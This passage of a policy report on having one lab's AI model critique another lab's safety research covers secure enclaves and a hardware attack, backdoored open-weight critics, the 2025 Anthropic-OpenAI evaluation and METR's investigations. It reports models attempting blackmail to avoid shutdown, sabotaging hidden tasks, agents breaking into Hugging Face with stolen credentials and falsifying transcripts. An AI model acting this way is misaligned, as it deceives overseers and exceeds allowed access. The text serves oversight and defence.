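The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design intends. They could not inspect all of the code that ran Gemini, because rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. They also couldn't independently rebuild the enclave's operating system, although its source code is public. Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, and it also signed and verified the attestation that the machines were safe. To avoid relying on one company for all of this, Lab A should insist on a cloud company that Lab B doesn't own, and have someone else verify the attestation.

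Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. Data would then have to pass between chips, and the 2024 pilot's write-up warns that the timing of this traffic could leak information about the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of connections between chips out of their design. Trask and colleagues say their next step is enclaves that span many machines.

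Lab A can't simply buy a finished version from one of the large developers. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's Private AI Compute, which uses similar hardware, as hard to verify because outsiders can't inspect its software. It also describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview that doesn't provide a deployable system.

### Weaknesses of the hardware

An enclave's security depends on its chips. In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protections built into Intel and AMD processors. The attacker inserts a small device between a memory chip and its slot to record the data passing through. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple and says it takes three minutes, though the attacker also needs control of the core of the operating system. According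 to SecurityWeek, the recordings can reveal the keys the chip uses to sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can run AI software without Nvidia's protections while making it appear protected.

Both labs check the signature on an attestation before sending the weights and the dossier. Someone with a stolen signing key could forge a valid attestation for an unprotected machine, and the labs would send both to it.

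Because the attack requires physical access, it matters who owns the building. An enclave at Lab A's site would give Lab B little protection, because Lab A's staff could open the machine. Putting it at Lab B's site would expose the dossier to Lab B's staff in the same way. A guarded data centre run by a third company is safer, although both labs must then trust that company's staff. The labs could also agree to accept attestations only from particular chips in that data centre, so that a key stolen from a machine elsewhere would be useless.

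Ordinary mistakes could be just as damaging. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone could start an enclave in debugging mode, which lets outsiders watch it, or revive an old version with a known flaw that Lab B's key server still accepts. If the cloud company hosts the key server, it may be able to decrypt the weights, so Lab B should run its own. Running its own key server isn't enough for models that need SL4 or SL5 protection, because RAND's standard requires the key to be created and kept inside the protected hardware.

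Encryption also may not protect the weights forever. A thief could copy the encrypted file from the host's storage and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. Lab B can reduce this risk by deleting the file as soon as the review ends.

These weaknesses are a reason not to put the most dangerous models in a shared enclave yet, but an enclave could still be useful for a review. Sending the dossier to an API gives Lab B the text, so Lab A would be better protected by an enclave that an attacker could defeat only with physical access and considerable skill. Lab B would be taking a new risk, so it might reasonably offer an older or smaller model first.

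### Running an open-weight critic

If the licence allows it, Lab A can run an open-weight critic on a computer with no internet connection, so the dossier never has to leave the building. A large model needs powerful hardware, but a leading lab will have it.

The loss in quality is smaller than it used to be. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Closed models have since improved, and the best open-weight models are now some months behind. General ability is only a rough guide to how well a model finds flaws in research, so the gap for this job could be larger or smaller.

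A more unusual worry is that the model might have hidden behaviour. Publishing the weights doesn't rule this out, because nobody can work out from a trillion numbers what the model will do in every situation. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could produce a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase or topic appears in its input. Researchers have built models like this to study them, and ordinary testing can easily miss the trigger.

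A critic's hidden behaviour could take two forms. The model might send the dossier to someone or insert harmful code into a script that Lab A later runs. Isolation largely prevents this if Lab A gives the critic no network connection and treats any code it writes as untrusted. The model might also deliberately leave certain flaws out of its critique, such as a weakness in monitoring that the critic's developer would like to exploit. Isolation can't prevent this, and the critique would look like an honest review that hadn't found those flaws.

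Lab A can test for selective silence by planting different kinds of errors in a copy of the report and checking whether the critic consistently misses one kind. It can also give the same pages to another developer's open-weight model. Neither test rules out silence triggered by something that appears only in the real dossier. But a closed model could have the same problem, and Lab A would have fewer ways to investigate it, because it couldn't examine the model's internal activity or be sure it was testing the same version each time.

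Autonomous models can also endanger the computers they run on without deliberate sabotage. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a request for information from industry, lists the actions of deployed AI agents among the threats to secure systems. Lab A should therefore isolate any critic that can run commands, even if it trusts the developer.

### Dividing the dossier between critics

Lab A could run critics in two places. It could send only the less sensitive part of the dossier to Lab B's API, under zero retention, and have an open-weight model on an isolated machine read the complete dossier. Lab A could then compare their findings on the part both read. If the open-weight model finds nearly everything that Lab B's model does, Lab A has little reason to send Lab B more.

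If it finds much less, Lab A has evidence that an enclave would be worth the trouble. Lab A could then propose a small trial to Lab B, using one chapter of the report and a model that fits on a single chip. Both labs' lawyers and engineers could work through the approvals before either lab has much at stake.

Dividing the dossier could make it harder to catch flaws that show up only when a critic compares the secret material with the rest, such as a training script that contradicts a claim in the report. Only the open-weight critic would see both, and it may be the weaker reviewer. Lab A's researchers should find where the report depends on withheld material and check those places themselves.

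## Arranging a direct exchange between two labs

Lab A and Lab B could arrange the review without a third organisation. The best precedent is from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. But neither company showed the other any unpublished research, so Lab A and Lab B would have to work out for themselves how to handle secrets, disputes and competition law.

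### The 2025 exercise

The two companies ran their tests in June and July 2025, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report. They published separate reports on August 27. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because its testing software didn't work well with that model's API.

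OpenAI reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, and each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models that would have interfered with the tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes this as temporary special access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider use of Claude soon afterwards.

OpenAI ran tests in four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI did | Main result |
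|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Tried to make the models reveal a secret or break rules set by the developer of an app | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% on protecting a password |
| Jailbreaking | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Hallucination | Asked factual questions without letting the models search the web | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more false statements |
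| Scheming | Ran 13 scenarios that tempted the models to cheat or lie, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

The hallucination results show how much a comparison between models depends on the choice of score. On a test of facts about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On a test of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. Over 100 questions, one that refuses 70 gets 15 right and 15 wrong, and one that refuses none gets 50 right and 50 wrong. A lab could embarrass the maker of either model by reporting only the number of right answers or only the number of wrong ones.

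The jailbreaking test shows how a tester can find faults that aren't there. An AI grader scored the answers. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, a landlord who disliked babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 recommended applying the same lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a failure. If OpenAI had published only the scores, it would have made its competitor's models look worse than they were.

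Anthropic relied more heavily on its own models. Claude agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models under test, and an investigator agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. Another set of tests, SHADE-Arena, measured whether a model could carry out a hidden harmful task while doing an ordinary one.

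According to the unofficial summary, Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or bioweapons or plan terrorist attacks. Every model sometimes flattered users and, in some scenarios, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Claude models were the most successful at hidden sabotage, largely because they were better at long tasks. In extreme test scenarios, o3 wrongly refused about 4% of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1%. OpenAI's figure of 70% is compatible with these results because it comes from factual questions that the Claude models were uncertain about.

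### Limits and lessons of the exercise

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, and human testers had found many of its conversational attacks by working on particular OpenAI models. Claude might have had other weaknesses that those attacks didn't expose. OpenAI's models also accept a separate message from the app's developer, which Claude had no equivalent for, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison to make it fairer. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 on a test of tutoring a student without giving away the answer.

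Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that OpenAI advises against for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the start of the model's answer, which OpenAI doesn't let outside customers do. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score much of the output, so any bias in Claude's judgement could have affected the results for both companies' models.

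Models also sometimes recognised that they were being tested. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, Opus 4 reasoned that the situation "might be a test of decision-making under pressure". A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's results broadly agreed with its own view of where its models needed work, such as flattery and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic had also tested some areas that OpenAI paid less attention to, including whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior". OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought shared software and standards would make the next round easier. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, concluded that no single team could explore every useful idea for a test. It also released test materials for people outside the two companies to use.

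Both companies tested only publicly available models, and OpenAI had replaced some of its tested models with GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. Neither company gave the other a draft risk report, training code or logs from an internal experiment. Claude did examine a competitor's models, the closest the exercise came to cross-lab critique, but it evaluated the models' behaviour rather than the competitor's research.

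There is no sign that Anthropic and OpenAI repeated or extended the exchange in 2026. Related work continued without OpenAI as a partner. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. The team came from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the company Theorem and MATS, a research training programme. A lab can do this kind of work on a competitor's released model without the competitor's help, which may be one reason nobody has needed a second formal exchange. A review of unpublished research would still require the other lab's cooperation.

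### Elon Musk's proposal

In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, proposed that leading AI companies give each other a week or two of early access to their new models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that Musk also wanted the companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. Under his proposal, the government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem raised. Musk argued that "competitors can keep each other honest" and doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could decide whether a model was safe to release.

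Musk repeated the idea at the All-In Summit on September 15. According to 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, each company would open its API to competitors before a launch so that they could run their own safety tests on the model. Musk compared this to having someone else proofread a book, because authors stop seeing their own mistakes. He also worried that developers were tuning models to pass familiar tests. He based the arrangement on the film industry's age ratings, which studios set up themselves when they faced government censorship. He thought the companies could begin at once, though Congress might eventually create a regulator.

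Specialist evaluators already get about a week or two, judging by the cases miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week for most of the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before launch |
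| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which studies biological risks | Eight days |

That is long enough to run an existing set of tests, but far short of the 70 days that Lab A's two-round review might take. The workload could also be a problem. If five labs each released a major model every two months, each lab would have 24 competing models to review every year. At two weeks each, that would keep a team busy for 48 weeks.

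Musk's plan does not specify what each side would get to see. A competitor given a week with an unreleased model would learn how good it was, and perhaps when to launch its own. Musk suggested checking the logs for copying, since an attempt at distillation should leave traces there. But the developer could also find the reviewers' private test questions in those logs and train its next model on them. He also suggested publishing the testing tools as open source, which would help smaller companies take part but make it easier to tune a model to the tests. The companies could avoid this by publishing the software and keeping the questions secret.

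Trust between the particular companies also matters. OpenAI decided in August to stop supplying Cursor because of Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, but would have to give SpaceX access to its unreleased models. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Musk wanted Chinese labs to cooperate too. Anthropic has accused three of these labs of distilling Claude and would be unlikely to give them its next model early.

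### Whether a competitor would review honestly

Suppose Lab B says that Lab A's new model helps users make a weapon, and Lab A replies that the answers are harmless. Musk's plan provides no one to settle the dispute. If the launch has to wait until the labs agree, Lab B gains time for its own product whether or not the fault is real. Lab B could cause this delay without lying, by reporting an alarming score without checking the transcripts, as OpenAI could have done with the landlord's question.

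Labs that review each other repeatedly might instead become too lenient. Lab B knows that Lab A will review its next model, so it has a reason to keep its objections mild in the hope of getting the same treatment. Outsiders might find this harder to notice than a public quarrel, because a lenient review looks much like a review of a safe model.

Competitors can still be useful reviewers because few other people know as much about how these models fail. Their researchers build similar systems and have test questions that the developer has never seen. They also have a commercial reason to keep looking after a friendlier reviewer would have stopped. Lab B's motives matter little if it supplies the exact prompts and Lab A gets the same dangerous answers.

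The 2025 exercise gives this view some support. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model was better aligned than its own, and OpenAI corrected errors that had made its competitor look worse. But the models were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's launch by finding a fault. Their honesty is therefore only weak evidence of what they would do if a release depended on the result.

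Cross-lab critique changes these incentives because Lab A runs Lab B's model itself. Lab B's staff don't write the findings and don't need to see them. To bias the review, Lab B would have to alter the model or its instructions, and Lab A could make this harder to hide by using a fixed version of the model and planting a few errors for it to find. Lab A has the stronger temptation to interfere, since it receives the critique first and could quietly ignore any findings it dislikes. An agreement between the labs therefore needs to guard against suppressed findings at least as carefully as against invented ones.

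### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about vulnerabilities and threats voluntarily as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If one member discovered a prompt that got past several companies' safeguards, for example, it could warn the others. As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, the members do not share unreleased models with one another, and xAI is not a member.

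Warnings like this are easier to share than a dossier because they are short, are useful to every member, and reveal little about the sender's next product. If both labs are members, Lab A could use the Forum to tell the others about a weakness that the critic finds in several companies' models. The Forum's existing exchanges don't give one member permission to read another's internal research, so the labs would still need their own agreement for that.

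### Competition law in the US and the EU

Competition law is a problem because two competitors would be exchanging confidential information. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, but they usually judge an exchange of information by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. The obvious benefit of a safety review should help the labs' case. Losing would still be expensive, because private parties who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

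Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers similar agreements. It can be stricter about sharing information, because the European Commission treats some exchanges as illegal by their nature and doesn't have to prove that they affected the market. A single exchange can be enough to break the law. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list planned prices and, for future products, the features that matter to consumers among their examples of especially sensitive information. An unreleased model's test scores could well count as such features. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

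The EU also allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions. It must produce real benefits, pass a fair share of them on to consumers, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave enough competition in the market. Lab A could argue that finding errors in a risk report makes its model safer for users, but it would have trouble showing that the review required giving Lab B's product managers the launch schedule.

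Most of a critique covers code, statistics and reasoning, which are unlikely to help the labs coordinate prices or products. The labs should focus their precautions on the parts that could.

| Part of the dossier or critique | What Lab B could learn from it | A safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned launch date | When to launch its own model or change its prices | Leave it out and give the critic only a deadline for the review |
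| Scores for an unreleased model | How strong Lab A's next product will be | Let the critic read them, but not Lab B's staff |
| Computing costs | How cheaply Lab A could sell the model | Leave them out, or give a wide range |
| Training methods | Where Lab A's research is heading | Summarise them, or let only the critic read them |
| A fault in the test code | Usually very little | Share it if both labs find this useful |
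| A weakness common to many labs' models | Very little about Lab A's business | Report it through the Frontier Model Forum |

The law is unsettled on whether showing a document to Lab B's model counts as showing it to Lab B, and the answer probably depends on who can read the logs. If the model runs in an enclave and sends its findings only to Lab A, no one at Lab B learns anything that could influence its prices or plans. But the labs will find it hard to argue that only a machine read the document if Lab B stores it where its researchers can search it. The measures that protect Lab A's secrets therefore also reduce the legal risk.

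The exchange can also reveal information about Lab B. If Lab B offers an unreleased model as the critic, Lab A will find out how good that model is. Using a model that is already on sale avoids this.

### Separate review teams and government clearance

Companies planning a merger often have to examine each other's confidential records while they still compete. They usually appoint a clean team, a small group of people who may see the records but don't work on prices, sales or product plans. Lab B could form a clean team from any engineers who have to help run the critic. It should record their names, keep the files out of its ordinary systems, and bar the team from related product work for, say, six months.

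Staffing a clean team is harder for an AI lab than for most companies. The people best qualified to understand a safety experiment may also train the next model, and they can't forget a useful training method when the review ends. Lab B could use its security or legal staff for most of the work and bring in a researcher only if the critic fails. If the critic runs without help, the clean team might need only two or three people.

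The labs can also ask antitrust authorities about their plan before they begin. Companies can describe a plan to the US Department of Justice, which then states whether it currently intends to challenge it. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Authorities can move quickly when they think a matter is urgent. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US agencies promised to answer requests about health-related cooperation within seven days.

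Clearance covers only the plan that the labs described, so they would need to seek it again if they later wanted to share more. In the United States, it also doesn't stop a customer or a smaller competitor from suing. Another US law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits damages to the actual loss if companies notify the government of a joint research project within 90 days of signing the agreement. One lab's model reviewing another's research might qualify as a joint project, but Lab A's lawyers would need to confirm that.

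Even with safeguards of this kind, it would be unwise for the labs to agree on release dates. If Lab A promised not to launch until Lab B was satisfied, it would give a competitor a veto over its product. A court could see that as an agreement to limit supply, even if the safety concern was sincere. Lab A should make the launch decision alone after reading the critique. If someone else must be able to stop a launch, that power should belong to a government or an independent body, such as the federally overseen standards body that, according to Axios, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July.

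### The agreement between Lab A and Lab B

Besides permission to act on the findings, a notice period and a fixed version of the critic, the agreement should cover the points below. The time limits are suggestions.

| Clause | What the labs should agree |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The critic will look for errors in one named risk report and the evidence behind it |
| Material | A schedule lists what the critic may read, what Lab A has withheld, and what must stay out because of competition law |
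| People | Each lab names everyone who may see the dossier or the findings and keeps them away from pricing and launch decisions |
| Use of the dossier | Lab B may not store it, train on it or use it to plan products |
| Safeguards | Lab B relaxes named filters for this review and provides a contact for blocked requests |
| Evidence | Every finding cites the file, transcript or line of code that supports it |
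| Replies | Lab A answers each serious finding in writing within 20 working days |
| Urgent dangers | Lab A tells Lab B within two days if a finding reveals a serious weakness in Lab B's models |
| Publication | Lab A publishes a summary by a fixed date, whatever the critic finds |
| Release | Lab A alone decides whether and when to release its model |
| Ending | Lab B deletes any remaining copies and confirms this in writing, and Lab A keeps the critique |

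Lab A will probably find the publication clause the hardest to accept. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they fear that findings could reveal trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but a lab with complete control could publish only the reviews that went well. Lab A could keep the right to remove trade secrets and dangerous details but give up the right to cancel publication. It would mark each removal and state how many serious findings the critic made, how many it accepted and how many remain in dispute.

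The labs should fix the publication date before the critic starts. Anthropic and OpenAI released their 2025 reports on the same day, so neither could read the other's published criticism before deciding what to publish. In a one-way review, setting the date in advance at least prevents Lab A from delaying publication in the hope of a better result. If Lab B wants its own research reviewed in return, the two reviews should run at the same time, and neither lab should see the other's findings until both are complete. This makes it harder for the labs to trade one mild review for another.

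For disputes, the labs could use wording like this:

> Lab A will accept each serious finding, reject it with reasons, or mark it as unresolved. The critic will read Lab A's reasons and may maintain its objection. Neither lab will describe an unresolved finding as settled. Anyone requesting a correction to a finding must identify an error in the evidence, and the original finding will stay in the record.

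The last sentence protects Lab A against false alarms without letting it erase them. It also protects Lab B, whose model may make an embarrassing mistake that Lab B would prefer to remove. Lab A should ask the critic for one judgement on the conclusion and another on the evidence, because a single "pass" would hide any difference between them. Anthropic noted, for example, that METR and an internal team both accepted the risk estimate in the company's 2025 sabotage risk report but doubted parts of the argument.

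Lab A should also send the full critique, as soon as the critic produces it, to someone outside the team that wrote the report, such as the lab's internal review team or a safety committee of its board. The report's writers would then have to answer a difficult finding rather than decide whether to share it.

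## Putting an independent body between the labs

If Lab A and Lab B don't trust each other enough for a direct exchange, they could ask an independent organisation to run the review. This host would keep the dossier from Lab B's staff and the critic's raw output from Lab A's staff, and it would publish what the critic found. But the host would also need Lab B's permission, and no evaluator is publicly known to have permission to run one lab's model on another lab's confidential research. METR comes closest, because it already works with several labs' models and confidential information.

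### How the host would run a review

In a broker arrangement, the host makes a separate agreement with each lab, and the labs exchange nothing directly. A review could go like this:

1. **Sign the agreements.** The host promises Lab A to keep the dossier confidential. It gets a licence from Lab B, and from any other company whose model it wants to use, to run that model on a competitor's safety research and pass on the findings.
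2. **Receive the dossier.** Lab A puts the report, code and transcripts on machines that only named members of the host's staff can open. It also lists what it has withheld.
3. **Choose where each critic runs.** The host can run open-weight models on its own computers. For Lab B's closed model, it needs either an API with zero data retention or a secure enclave.
4. **Run the critics.** Each model gets the same instructions and, where security allows, the same material. The host saves everything the models write, including reviews that found nothing.
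5. **Check the findings.** The host's researchers look up each alleged error in the code or transcripts and ask Lab A to respond to the serious ones.
6. **Take out the secrets.** The host writes a full version for Lab A and a shorter one for the public. Lab A can ask it to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but not to drop a finding.
7. **Publish and delete.** On a date agreed at the start, the host publishes the serious findings, Lab A's replies and a statement of whether the removals affected the conclusions. It then deletes the dossier.

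Even with a broker, Lab B would still receive the dossier's text if the broker used Lab B's ordinary API. The broker can leave out Lab A's name, but anyone at Lab B who read two pages about the training methods could probably guess they were Lab A's.

| What the review needs | How a host helps | What it can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | One licence can cover reviews for many labs | Lab B can still refuse |
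| Continuing access | The host can keep several companies' models available, and a quarrel between the two labs needn't affect it | Lab B can stop supplying the host, and a government can restrict the model |
| Disclosure | The host's staff can check material that Lab A would never show a competitor | The critic can't judge evidence it hasn't read |
| A safe place to run | Neither lab has to control the machine | Lab B's API still receives the text, and the host becomes a target for thieves |

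The host can also make distillation harder by passing on only the confirmed errors, which may be the best argument for persuading Lab B to take part.

A host reduces the number of agreements needed when more than three labs take part. Five labs that wanted to review one another's research would need ten two-way agreements, but only five if each signed with the host. Competition law still applies, because competitors can also collude through a go-between. The host must therefore keep launch dates, prices and similar facts from passing between its clients.

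### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The evaluators that labs have started letting into their offices are obvious candidates for the job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outsiders lasting access like an employee's. These evaluators are to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

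Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, but it can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

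Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand how tests of leading models can go wrong, to own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

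Accenture's role could become large. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

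OpenAI supports a similar industry-wide requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would make leading labs embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI has also let outsiders in for particular projects. METR's *Updates* describes one, published in October 2026, in which a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year.

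An embedded evaluator would make a better host than an organisation that only receives files, because it could check whether Lab A had left anything out of the dossier. METR had to do this at OpenAI after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and in their second they pointed out that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each report, for six days in total, and eventually gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

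METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsified parts were small, but a critic that trusted every logged command would have been wrong about what the agents did. Lab A's dossier could have the same problem, and a host with access to Lab A's systems could check for this by comparing the transcripts with other records.

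### What METR's agreements let it see and publish

METR has worked under different terms at different companies. The comparison gives Lab A an idea of what a host might accept.

| Work | What METR could see | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, and private information about how it used and monitored AI | Redact or anonymise information about themselves, or withdraw without explanation |
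| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, summer 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted | Redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team | Require some redactions, but not veto the conclusions |

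The four-company report is the best precedent for a broker, because METR held secrets from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked each which of its private facts could be made public, and then wrote the public version. It gave the companies notice by showing them a draft a week before publication, but didn't ask for their approval. A host could review research in the same order, writing a private critique first and a public one later.

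METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. That would be harder for a broker that used several critics, because readers would want to know whether Claude, GPT or Gemini had found the most errors. Lab B may refuse to take part if the answer could embarrass it. The broker could publish the findings without saying which model made each one, and tell each provider privately how its own model did.

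OpenAI set tighter terms, limiting the investigation to seven questions and a fixed range of dates. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR also could not run the internal model that was most involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal in which METR argues that independent investigators need to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

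### Running one lab's model on another lab's secrets

METR's work at OpenAI shows why an evaluator might want an AI critic from a different company. Three people had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that METR had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol. Instances of the same model had taken part in the incident METR was investigating.

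One reader quoted an example from METR's footnotes in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another AI analyst to review the episode, and it suggested that the first analyst's account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR found no outright lies and no specific evidence that either analyst had deliberately played down the deception.

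Other readers asked whether METR could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. One noted that the report leaves unclear whether OpenAI had ruled this out or METR had thought connecting other models was too much work. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to object to Claude, since METR would have been sending OpenAI's raw reasoning traces to Anthropic's computers. An open-weight model on an isolated machine would have avoided this problem.

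A different critic might not have been stricter. One reader thought Claude models were as prone as GPT models to making excuses for misbehaviour. METR did not compare the two, so its experience is a reason to try cross-lab critique but not evidence that it works.

No public agreement appears to settle whether an evaluator may combine two labs' confidential material in this way. METR designed its rules to keep such material apart. It puts training methods, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category and keeps them behind information barriers. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it also makes a secret copy of its analysis software for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. A broker would need one small team that could handle both Lab A's dossier and Lab B's model, and both labs would have to agree to that.

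*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes something close to a broker. Labs would give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them and share the results while keeping the questions secret. Examples include Anthropic's tests of whether models turn against their users and the unpublished part of OpenAI's GDPval. The outside organisations would then be running other labs' models on one lab's confidential material, but the models would be answering questions instead of criticising research. Labs that agreed to this would have most of the contracts they needed for cross-lab critique.

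### The licence that Lab B would have to grant

A host can't avoid Lab B's terms by being independent, because terms like Anthropic's also forbid supporting someone else's competing use. Its licence should cover this directly:

> Lab B allows the host to run the named models on confidential safety research from other developers, including Lab B's competitors. The host may give its findings to the developer whose research it reviewed, and that developer may act on them. Lab B will not ask whose research the host is reviewing. It will not suspend the host's access because of what the host finds or publishes.

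Lab B will want something in return for agreeing to the last two sentences. The host could promise to withhold the model's raw output, keep a record that an outside auditor can inspect for signs of distillation, and accept a limit on the number of findings per review.

The host should also pay for its use of Lab B's model. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free API credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth at OpenAI. Credits that Lab B donated for studying its own models may not cover work for a competitor. If the host relied on them, Lab B could also easily end the review by withdrawing them.

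Judging by the same $400,000 figure, a thorough review could cost much more than the $1,600 it would take to read Lab A's transcripts once. METR's review covered roughly 1,300 transcripts, which comes to about $300 each. That total included experiments, and the transcripts were extremely long, so Lab A shouldn't expect to pay the same rate for 40,000 short ones. But the host will still need money for repeated readings and for people to check the findings.

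### Comparing possible hosts

No existing organisation has everything a host needs.

| Host | Independence | Security | Skill | Power to compel labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator, such as METR | Takes no fees from labs, but uses their free credits and has social ties to their staff | Stronger since two near-misses in 2026, but much smaller than a lab's | Has reviewed several risk reports | None |
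| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Few commercial ties, but open to political pressure | Can handle classified material | Tests leading models before release | Usually little |
| Industry standards body | Depends on who pays for it and runs it | Would have to build it | Would have to hire it | Could make cooperation a condition of membership |
| Cloud provider | May build competing models or own shares in a lab | Strong, and already runs some closed models | Good at running models, with less experience of judging safety arguments | None beyond its contracts |

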